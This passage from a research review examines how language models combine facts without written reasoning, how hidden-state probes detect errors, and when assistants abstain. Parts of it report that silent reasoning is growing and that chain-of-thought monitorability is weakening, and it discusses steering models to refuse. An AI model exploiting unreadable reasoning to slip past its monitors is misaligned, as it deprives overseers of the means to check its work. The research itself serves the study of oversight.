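*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces a similar failure to its cause in a small model trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. Many of these facts appeared in training both on their own and as part of two-hop questions, but 5% appeared only on their own. When the second step of a question needed one of that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers had formed the correct bridge. The upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into output, but had never learned to use a bridge to look up these facts. A monitor that checked for the bridge would have missed all of these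 failures.

The researchers' remedy, similar to back-patching, was to have the model pass through the same layers twice, so that the bridge went back through the part that looks up facts. Accuracy on the questions it had failed rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and to 84% when both were. On sentences made from real Wikidata facts, accuracy rose less, to 79% and 66%.

### Shortcuts and the SOCRATES dataset

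Deleting part of a question exposes a shortcut only if the model still gives the answer, so the test can miss a memorised association that only the whole question triggers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) therefore searched the kind of text that models learn from for documents containing both the subject and the answer. If the two never appear together, a model is very unlikely to have learned a direct link between them.

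Compositional Celebrities is an earlier test set with questions such as the capital of the country where a famous person was born. In 85% of its questions, including all those about capitals, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text. A right answer to such a question is therefore no evidence of two-step reasoning, though the overlap does not prove that a model used a shortcut.

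The SOCRATES dataset contains 7,232 questions whose subject and answer do not appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, the evaluation also excludes questions that the model could guess without the subject and responses in which it wrote down the bridge. The score is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly, among those where it knows both facts.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 7.6% when it answered without writing out its reasoning and 92.8% when it could write it out. Almost no questions were answered correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it. On the researchers' comparison set, which had the same mix of questions but no precautions against shortcuts, the average score without written reasoning was about three times as high.

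The 7.6% mostly reflects questions whose bridge is a year, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. These make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96%, and GPT-4o got 5.7% of them right. When the bridge was a country, it got 84.5% right. There are at most 166 country questions, but sampling error could not plausibly explain so large a gap, so a model's overall score for silent reasoning depends heavily on which questions the test contains. Sohee Yang and colleagues speculate that the gap arises because training text combines facts about countries more often.

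The researchers also ran Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, an open model, and found the bridge more often in the country questions than in the year questions. So across question types, a missing bridge is associated with failure. But an assistant can tell that a question depends on someone's year of birth without access to hidden states. Reading the hidden states would be worthwhile if it could separate right from wrong answers among the year questions, which this comparison did not test.

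### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorised combinations by making up the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on fictional couples and birthplaces. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such trios, the training also included the two-hop question, which asks where a person's spouse was born, and its answer, to show the models what to do. The team then asked the models this question about the other 243 trios.

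The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well when they could write out the intermediate step ("the person Russ is married to, Hay") before answering, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The team then trained Llama 3 8B to make the intermediate step readable in one of its middle layers. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its direct answers did not improve.

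Direct answers did beat chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one fact was invented. In one example of the last condition, the team taught Llama 3 8B a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created the person's favourite language. The model got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when asked for the second fact directly. No text could have contained these combinations, so the 20% is solid evidence that models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step.

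*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same sort of failure with 100,000 made-up people. For a person X in a held-out group, a model could name X's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it was almost always wrong when asked for "the birthday of X's friend".

Both studies show that a model can know each fact and still fail to combine them. An assistant that checked itself by asking "Who is Russ's spouse?" and "Where was Hay born?" would answer both correctly, but its original answer could still have named the wrong city. If it used those two replies to answer again, it would probably get the city right. Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from failures on invented facts, because a model may store facts learned in brief extra training differently from those learned in its original training.

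### Newer models

Models have become much better at silent reasoning since GPT-4o. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60% of a set of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. The questions paired facts that rarely appear together in print, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. For the 60% score, the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, it scored 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test suppressed it by other means, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

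Open models remain unreliable on such questions. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, with their written reasoning switched off, on chains of real facts that each model knew individually. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two remembered facts correctly in 37% to 64% of cases, and four facts in at most 12%. The researchers also tested the same models with the facts in the prompt, using invented names so that memory could not help and adding 16 other chains as distractions. The models then combined two facts correctly every time.

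The strongest models now do much more than this without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.

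The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps.

These results concern steps missing from the written text, and a reading of the hidden states might still find them. But they do mean that error rates measured on LLaMA 2 can't be assumed to hold for other models. If a model is right more often when it answers without writing out the step, fewer of its confident answers are wrong, and any rule that withholds them will withhold more correct ones. The factor (1 − w)/(1 − r) could rise or fall. Stronger models may represent intermediate steps more clearly, which would make a missing step stronger evidence of an error, or they may compress several steps into forms that no current method can read.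 The assistant's developers have to measure r and w on the model it will use.

### Can a shortcut go stale?

The case for abstaining looks weak so far, but average error rates may not capture the problem with shortcuts. If Texas moved its capital, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin would fail, but the assistant's past record would not show this because it dates from when Austin was still the capital. Shortcuts can also fail in unusual cases such as Canberra, which are too rare to change the average much. If this argument is right, a missing step is weak evidence of how accurate the assistant has been, and better evidence of whether its answers will update when the facts change.

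Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, provides a close test of the first half of the argument. Shi trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as that gelato comes from Portugal, and then asked two-hop questions that depended on them, such as the capital of the country where gelato originated. The models could repeat the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but after ordinary training they answered only about 30% of the 213 two-hop questions correctly. One still answered "Rome" to the gelato question. Before the change, the models had answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly based on the original facts.

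Shi's measurements point to an old bridge still in use, rather than the stale shortcut this resembles. At the words that stand for the bridge, Shi compared the hidden state with the states the unaltered model produces when given the names of the old and new countries. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state was closer to the new country's in only 38% of questions after training, up from 23% before, so the model was still using the old bridge for most questions. When Shi replaced only that hidden state with the model's own state for the new country, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%.

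The model had an intermediate step, but it was out of date. A monitor that only checked whether some country was present could find Italy and accept "Rome". To catch the error, the monitor would need the updated country, Portugal, and anyone who could supply that could give it to the assistant directly.

Answers are more often correct when the *right* bridge is present. Under three of the training methods Shi compared, the models got 36% to 45% of questions right when the bridge mostly matched the new entity, and 14% to 24% when it did not. Shi also devised a training method that adds a penalty of ‖h − e‖²/‖e‖², where h is the hidden state at the bridge and e is the unaltered model's state when it reads the new entity in a neutral sentence. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B got 71% of the questions right, more than it got right with the original facts. For developers who update a model's knowledge,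 using internal readings in training may be more useful than using them to decide when the model should abstain.

True shortcuts do exist in these models. In a related experiment, Shi replaced the subject of a question with one that has a different bridge, and the unaltered Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer 7.9% of the time. A shortcut would produce this result, but so would a habit of guessing popular answers. Either way, these cases are a minority, and a missing bridge would be a very crude way to find them. When Shi applied the logit lens to facts that the model knew, the bridge ranked among the top ten word-pieces in at most 0.1% of cases. An assistant that abstained whenever the bridge was missing from that list would abstain on nearly every two-hop question, including the many it gets right.

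In everyday use, most stale answers probably occur simply because the world changed after the model's training ended. The model's individual facts are then out of date too, so it can give an outdated answer even when the intermediate step is readable in its internals. For example, someone who asks for the spouse of a country's president shortly after an election may get the former president's spouse because the model's intermediate step was the former president.

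The evidence better supports the claim that a missing step matters more in unusual cases. Silent accuracy on SOCRATES was about a third of that on the comparison set, so models do much worse when no text mentions the subject and the answer together. But this also means that shortcuts are often right where they exist, since documents tend to mention two names together because the two are related. Failing to find "France" is therefore weak evidence of an error about the Eiffel Tower, which thousands of documents connect with Paris. When the question is about an obscure architect's birthplace, a missing step is more likely to mean that the assistant is guessing, because it has no common association to rely on either.

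If the middle fact has changed, the assistant can look it up, but a shortcut may override a fact in the prompt, as Yiran Yang and colleagues' test with contradicting documents suggested. Detkov and colleagues recorded perfect scores with facts in the prompt, but their chains used invented names, which the models had no old associations with. If Texas changed its capital, an assistant that had looked up the new one should therefore write it into its reasoning and derive the answer from it.

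## Error signals in hidden states, and why models answer anyway

Researchers can look for Texas behind the answer "Austin" only if they know that Texas is the intermediate step. They can also ignore the steps and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to detect patterns in the hidden states that tend to accompany wrong answers. The probe learns from the hidden states behind answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong. An assistant could run such a probe on any question, including those where nobody knows the intermediate step.

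### How an error probe works

To train a probe, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers and save the hidden state h at one layer and one word. They label each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0. The simplest kind of probe, a logistic regression, computes

p(error) = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for most of the wrong answers and low for most of the right ones. Scoring a new answer then takes only a few thousand multiplications, far less work than a Patchscopes search for a bridge.

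The usual measure of a probe is its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe that reads the model's hidden state at the last word of a programming request, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. Long requests tend to be harder, so some of that score could come from length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

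An error probe produces a score without an explanation. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how much a probe can reveal about what went wrong. They took failed solutions to hard maths problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and restarted each model from many points in its solutions to see whether it could still reach the right answer. The models could hardly ever solve some problems, even from the beginning. In other solutions, the model could have recovered from any point, so another attempt might have worked. In the rest, it could have recovered until one step ruined the solution.

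Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. With a cut-off of 50%, it missed 81% of the 8B model's solutions that a single step had ruined, and about the same share of attempts at problems the model could not solve. It missed only 47% of the solutions where another attempt might have worked. An assistant deciding whether to abstain needs the opposite, because abstaining makes most sense on problems the model cannot solve. A probe with a different training design caught the solutions ruined by one step more readily than those where another attempt might have worked, so the pattern is not a fixed limit of the hidden states. But no single probe found the ruinous step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the solution.

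Searching a model's hidden states for a named intermediate step, or "bridge", identifies a fact to look up but is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong.

### Hidden Error Awareness

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claims for error probes, in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had nine open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, write out solutions to competition maths problems. For each model, they trained a probe on the hidden states at the last word of its solutions to 100 problems.

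For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 on 200 new problems. On the same problems, the AUROC was 0.67 for the model's stated confidence and 0.82 for agreement among five separate attempts. Across the five models with results on new problems, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

The model gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, slightly below the 4.87 it gave its right ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, it stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe put the chance of error above 50%. These are the most important cases to catch. But the probe's usefulness also depends on how many right solutions combine high stated confidence with a high predicted chance of error, because the assistant would withhold those too.

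The signal appeared by the end of the first step, where a probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. But their text classifier was very simple and only weighted the words that appeared. Subhnil and colleagues used richer features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, and got an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 on whole solutions, within 0.04 of their own probe. A better text classifier may therefore be able to detect part of what looks like concealment.

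The headline AUROC of 0.95 is also less reliable than it looks. In another analysis of the same 3B model, on 89 problems, the probe's AUROC at the last word was only 0.80. The highest figure in the study, 0.98 for the 72B model, comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. That model solved only 33% of them, compared with 65% for the 14B model from the same family, which is odd for a much larger model. One possible explanation is that many of its solutions were cut off or badly formatted. If so, a probe at the last word might mainly have detected unfinished text.

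A probe can also succeed by recognising hard problems, without detecting anything about a particular solution. To check this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. The wrong solutions scored higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three models, but by only 0.13 in the 14B model. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they scored slightly lower than the right ones, but with only 14 problems, that difference could easily be chance.

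*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to comparisons between questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still helped separate two answers to the same question. So hidden states do seem to carry a signal about individual answers, though it is probably much weaker than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests.

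Developers need to know how much a probe adds to the other evidence an assistant would have. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline from the question, the text of the answer, the output probabilities, the stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model, though the Llama gain shrank to 0.04 when the baseline included the full response. When the task was to spot invented catalogue numbers for security flaws, the gain was at most 0.004. There was little room for improvement because the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the Qwen model.

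Probes can still be useful despite these small gains, because they need almost no extra compute, while repeating a question several times takes several times the compute of answering it once. An assistant that lacks the compute for the full baseline might get much of the same information from a probe.

### Trying to repair the answer

If a direction in the hidden state signals an error, changing the hidden state along that direction might correct the answer. Yuan and colleagues tried this by *steering*, which means altering hidden states while the model is running. They used

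h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes everything that lies along the error direction, and a larger α pushes the hidden state past that point. The best result was a gain of 4 percentage points in the 7B model with α at 8. The same setting cost the 3B model 6 points.

They also had each model write 12 solutions per problem and picked the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model got 62% right this way and the 7B model 70%. Taking the most common answer gave 75% for both, and for about nine in ten problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was right. Asking a model to revise its solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revising, accuracy rose by only 1 point.

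Finally, they tried *patching*, which copies hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Fully replacing the states cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two states equally cut it to zero. A variant that subtracted the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but all the figures for that model in this test fit a sample of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

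Yuan and colleagues compare the error signal to a thermometer, which can show a fever but cannot cure it. The patching results are weaker evidence for this than Yuan and colleagues suggest, since a blend of hidden states from two different texts may be unusable whatever role the signal plays. An assistant can still use the signal to abstain, because it can withhold an answer that is probably wrong without knowing how to fix it. The failed revisions matter more in practice, because they mean that sending a flagged answer back to the same model may not help.

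### Separating uncertainty from error

A probe that mostly catches low-confidence answers would add little, because the output probabilities already show low confidence. For confident answers, an assistant needs a signal that separates the wrong ones from the right ones. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. For Llama, it turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768. Each number in the longer list measures the strength of one feature.

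The researchers used 14,042 multiple-choice questions, half to find features and half to test them. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the output probabilities over the four options, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 if the model puts everything on one option and about 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain. Then they compared groups:

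- In Llama, 700 features were more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right ones. The researchers call these uncertainty features.
- Another 255 were more active in confident wrong answers than in confident right ones. These are the incorrectness features.
- A further 102 passed both tests and so mix the two signals.

An assistant would want to use the incorrectness features to detect confident errors, but they predicted errors little better than chance. When the researchers suppressed them one at a time in Llama, 68% of those tested made almost no difference to accuracy. The category may also depend heavily on where the line between confident and uncertain is drawn. When the researchers moved that line to the median, only 7.5% of these features stayed in the category, and most of the others joined the mixed group. The researchers also tested thousands of features without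 correcting for the number of tests, so some may have qualified by chance.

The mixed features did better. The researchers trained a classifier on just three of them, from one middle layer of Llama, and withheld every answer whose estimated chance of being right fell below a cut-off:

| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| Offer the model an "I don't know" option | 91.2% | 63.7% |
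| Answer if the estimate is at least 30% | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| Answer if the estimate is at least 50% | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Answer if the estimate is at least 60% | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| Answer if the estimate is at least 70% | 42.8% | 86.6% |

The study highlights a rise in accuracy from 62% to 81%, at a *coverage* (the share of questions answered) of 53%. At that cut-off, the rule withholds 3,312 answers, of which about 1,330, or 40%, are right. The classifier's advantage over the model's own "I don't know" is just over 2 points when both have a coverage of about 90%. The advantage looks far larger at 53% coverage because the model said "I don't know" to only 9% of questions, so the classifier is withholding many more answers.

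An estimate below the 60% cut-off multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.4, while a missing bridge multiplied them by only 1.34 in LLaMA 2 7B. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough. It also covers all answers, and the three features partly track uncertainty, so the rule would probably do less well on confident answers alone. Output entropy separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the three features did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.79. A developer could therefore have done about as well on multiple-choice questions by using only the model's outputs.

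Patel, Chen and colleagues also suppressed 55 of the mixed features together, which raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut its entropy by 75%. An assistant should probably not use this intervention, since a model that becomes much more certain but barely more accurate is likely to be more overconfident.

### Errors that resemble memories

Confident errors are hard to detect partly because a model may produce them in much the same way as right answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association helps a model answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but it can also lead it to say that he was born there. Similarly, associating Sydney with Australia can help a model answer correctly that the Sydney Opera House is in Australia, but it can also lead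 it to name Sydney as the capital.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from passing from the subject, such as "Barack Obama", to the end of the question, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as one of association. Llama made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

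Methods that detect errors from internal signals and confidence did poorly on Llama's errors of association, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, but well on its other errors, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Similarly, when trained to refuse, the model learned to refuse only 33% of the questions behind errors of association, compared with 82% of those behind other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and are a much weaker indication of whether what it recalls is true.

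Errors of association occur mostly with famous subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 52% of Llama's answers were right, 14% were errors of association and 34% were other errors. For the least-read subjects, 1% were errors of association and 94% were other errors. An error probe should therefore help most with obscure subjects. With famous ones, an assistant that could not tell right answers from errors of association would lose almost four right answers for each such error it avoided by abstaining.

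### Familiar names switch off the default refusal

A model may have a usable warning signal and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit (a set of connected features) that is on by default and leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. When the question names Michael Batkin, who is unfamiliar, the circuit stays on and the model declines to say what sport Batkin plays. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said Batkin plays chess.

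A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked about. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* had earlier found similar directions for familiar and unfamiliar names, and used them to make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it didn't. The directions came from the model before its chat training but still affected the chat version, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

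Some models represent familiarity clearly but hardly ever act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with questions about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of the models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. Yet the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention refusing, which may have discouraged refusals, but the familiarity signal clearly had little effect. Familiarity also did not guarantee a right answer. The largest model was reliably right about only 19 of the 42 famous athletes under strict marking, and 33 under lenient marking.

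### Answering problems that have no answer

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, can identify a flaw in a question and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on maths problems that lacked essential information. One problem, for example, used the symbol ⊗ in an expression to be evaluated but didn't define it. The models were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information. The best model, Qwen3-14B, did so 54% of the time and the worst 17%. When the models failed, they either made up the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

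The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that would have run out of space, the model could correctly say "I don't know". In many, it could also explain the flaw when asked why the problem was unanswerable, although that question reveals that a flaw exists. A probe distinguished answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and its accuracy rose during the reasoning, in most cases to above 80% by the end.

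Liu and colleagues then used the probe to monitor the reasoning and prompted the model to consider abstaining when the signal was strong. This raised correct abstention to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 points. The models could act on the signal once a prompt drew attention to it. But a missing definition is easier to point out than a false memory, so the same method might help much less when someone asks where Obama was born.

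### When confidence does lead to abstention

Models do use some internal signals to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence from its output probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

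But confidence alone predicted abstention only weakly, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction. Abstaining also raised accuracy only a little, from 63.7% on all questions in the first round to 69.1% on those GPT-4o answered in the second. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's output probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. A program that withheld the least confident 57% of answers would probably have raised accuracy much more than GPT-4o's own abstentions did.

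The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causally affects abstention. They averaged its hidden states over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 where the preference was weak. Gemma answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect accuracy. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the difference to the hidden states in its middle layers cut the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

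This is good evidence that a direction in the hidden states controls abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers derived it from prompts that offered an abstain option, so it may also contain a tendency to choose that option regardless of confidence. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the behaviour being explained.

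Other work supports the idea of a general tendency to abstain. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. They found one direction for missing knowledge, another for ambiguous questions and a third for harmful requests. Adding any of them in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B could make the model abstain more often, including on questions it should have answered. Steering along one direction also affected the other kinds of question, so the three directions share a component. A developer who used them to make a model more careful about facts could also make it refuse harmless requests.

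Boosting the same internal features can also change one expression of doubt and leave another unchanged. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports boosting 20 features linked to uncertainty on questions where the model had wrongly committed to an answer. The model switched to "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases. Because the experiment included only questions the model was known to have answered wrongly, it does not show how often boosting would also change right answers to "I don't know". In a separate test of numerical confidence, boosting the features could not shift the model's rating because the model already put about 95% of its probability on the top score.

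### How far the findings fit together

Yuan and colleagues' failed repairs are compatible with the successful steering of Gemma. Yuan and colleagues tried to turn wrong answers into right ones, which requires the correct reasoning, whereas Kumaran and colleagues only changed whether the model answered. Steering barely affected how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. When it abstained on two thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right, compared with 53.7% when it abstained on 7%.

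A model can give a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining if abstention depends on confidence, and confidence depends largely on how familiar the subject is and how strongly the model associates it with an answer. That would explain why Claude declines to discuss Batkin but invents a paper for Karpathy. The link between familiarity and the confidence measured in GPT-4o and Gemma is a guess, since the experiments used different models and signals.

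It is less clear whether models use an error signal that confidence does not capture. In Gemma, any information about correctness beyond the two kinds of confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.51, close to chance. But Gemma may have had almost no such information to use, since a probe for correctness on the same hidden states had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from the output probabilities. It is still unknown whether a model would ignore a much stronger signal, like the one in Qwen2.5-3B.

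### Does the model know it is wrong?

Yuan and colleagues write that models "internally detect their own reasoning errors". The claim has some merit. A logistic regression is far too simple to check a maths solution, so if it can separate right solutions from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, the model must already have computed most of what distinguishes them.

But the probe learned which pattern to look for from people who had the correct answers. A teacher might learn to predict a pupil's mistakes from handwriting that gets smaller beforehand, even if the pupil doesn't know anything is wrong. The early signal is especially hard to call knowledge of an error, because after the first step of a solution the model may not have made the error yet. The probe may be forecasting failure from the difficulty of the problem or an unpromising start. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*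 (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) also points out that a model need not use information that a probe can extract. The paper's own probes, which looked for written reasoning that did not produce the answer, worked on wrong answers in a Llama model and on right answers in a Qwen model.

"Knows" is a fairer word when the model can also use the information, for example by declining to answer or explaining the problem. Claude meets this standard when it declines to name Batkin's sport. The reasoning models come close with unsolvable problems, since many can explain the flaw when asked. Qwen2.5-3B does not meet it on its maths errors, because it states high confidence in its wrong answers and does no better when asked to revise them. With Obama's birthplace, the hidden states may contain little sign of an error for the model to use.

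If a model can already report its doubts, a better prompt may be enough to bring them out. If only a probe can find the error signal, developers have to either add a separate program that reads the signal and holds the answer back, or train the model to act on it. That training can make the signal unreliable if it uses the probe's score as a reward.

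## When to answer, when to work out the step and when to abstain

A program that withholds risky answers needs a cut-off for how much risk is too much. Engineers have studied how to choose this cut-off since the 1950s and now call the subject *selective prediction*. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An assistant can also often work out the missing step, which may be better than answering without it or abstaining.

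### The answerer and the selector

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective system as a pair of functions, f and g. The answerer f produces an answer to every question. The selector g returns 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. In an assistant, f is the language model, and g could use the model's confidence, a probe's score, a search for the bridge or a combination of these.

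Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Its coverage is the average of g(x), the share of questions it answers. Its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y)·g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E is the average over questions, y is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An assistant that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 of those 80 wrong has 80% coverage and 5% selective risk.

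Moving the cut-off changes both the share of questions answered and the error rate among those answers, and plotting one against the other gives the *risk-coverage curve*. As the system answers fewer questions, the error rate falls quickly if the selector is good but doesn't fall if the selector abstains at random. The shape of the curve depends only on how the selector ranks the answers, so a score can be useful even if it isn't a true probability.

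Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two methods for deciding which questions an image classifier should answer. When the classifier answered 60% of the questions, its error rate was about 10% with the method that used its highest output probability, and more than 20% with the method that used the variation between repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

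El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some simple classifiers, in unfavourable cases a system that must never be wrong has to abstain on every question. Developers usually have to accept some errors and decide how many.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). To apply the idea to an assistant, let a right answer be worth 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is

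p − (1 − p)L

Answering has a positive expected value, and so is better than abstaining, when p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability of being right and L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, L is 1 and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If L is 9, it should be more than 90% likely to be right, and if L is 99, more than 99%. Equivalently, the assistant should answer when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed L.

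L might be below 1 in a casual quiz and in the hundreds for a question about a drug dose. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that realistic penalties are often hard to state, for example when a self-driving system has to decide when to disengage. The usual alternative is to fix a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses both this alternative and Chow's approach.

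Abstaining can also do harm. If a refusal is worth −a instead of 0, the assistant should answer when p > (L − a)/(1 + L). When L is 9 and a refusal does as much harm as a right answer does good (a = 1), the cut-off falls from 90% to 80%.

The rule requires the actual chance of being right, which may differ from the model's confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. For example, 90% confidence implies odds of 9 to 1, but if answers given at that confidence are right only 80% of the time, their true odds are 4 to 1. If L is between 4 and 9, an assistant that trusted the 90% would answer when it should abstain.

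### How much a missing step changes

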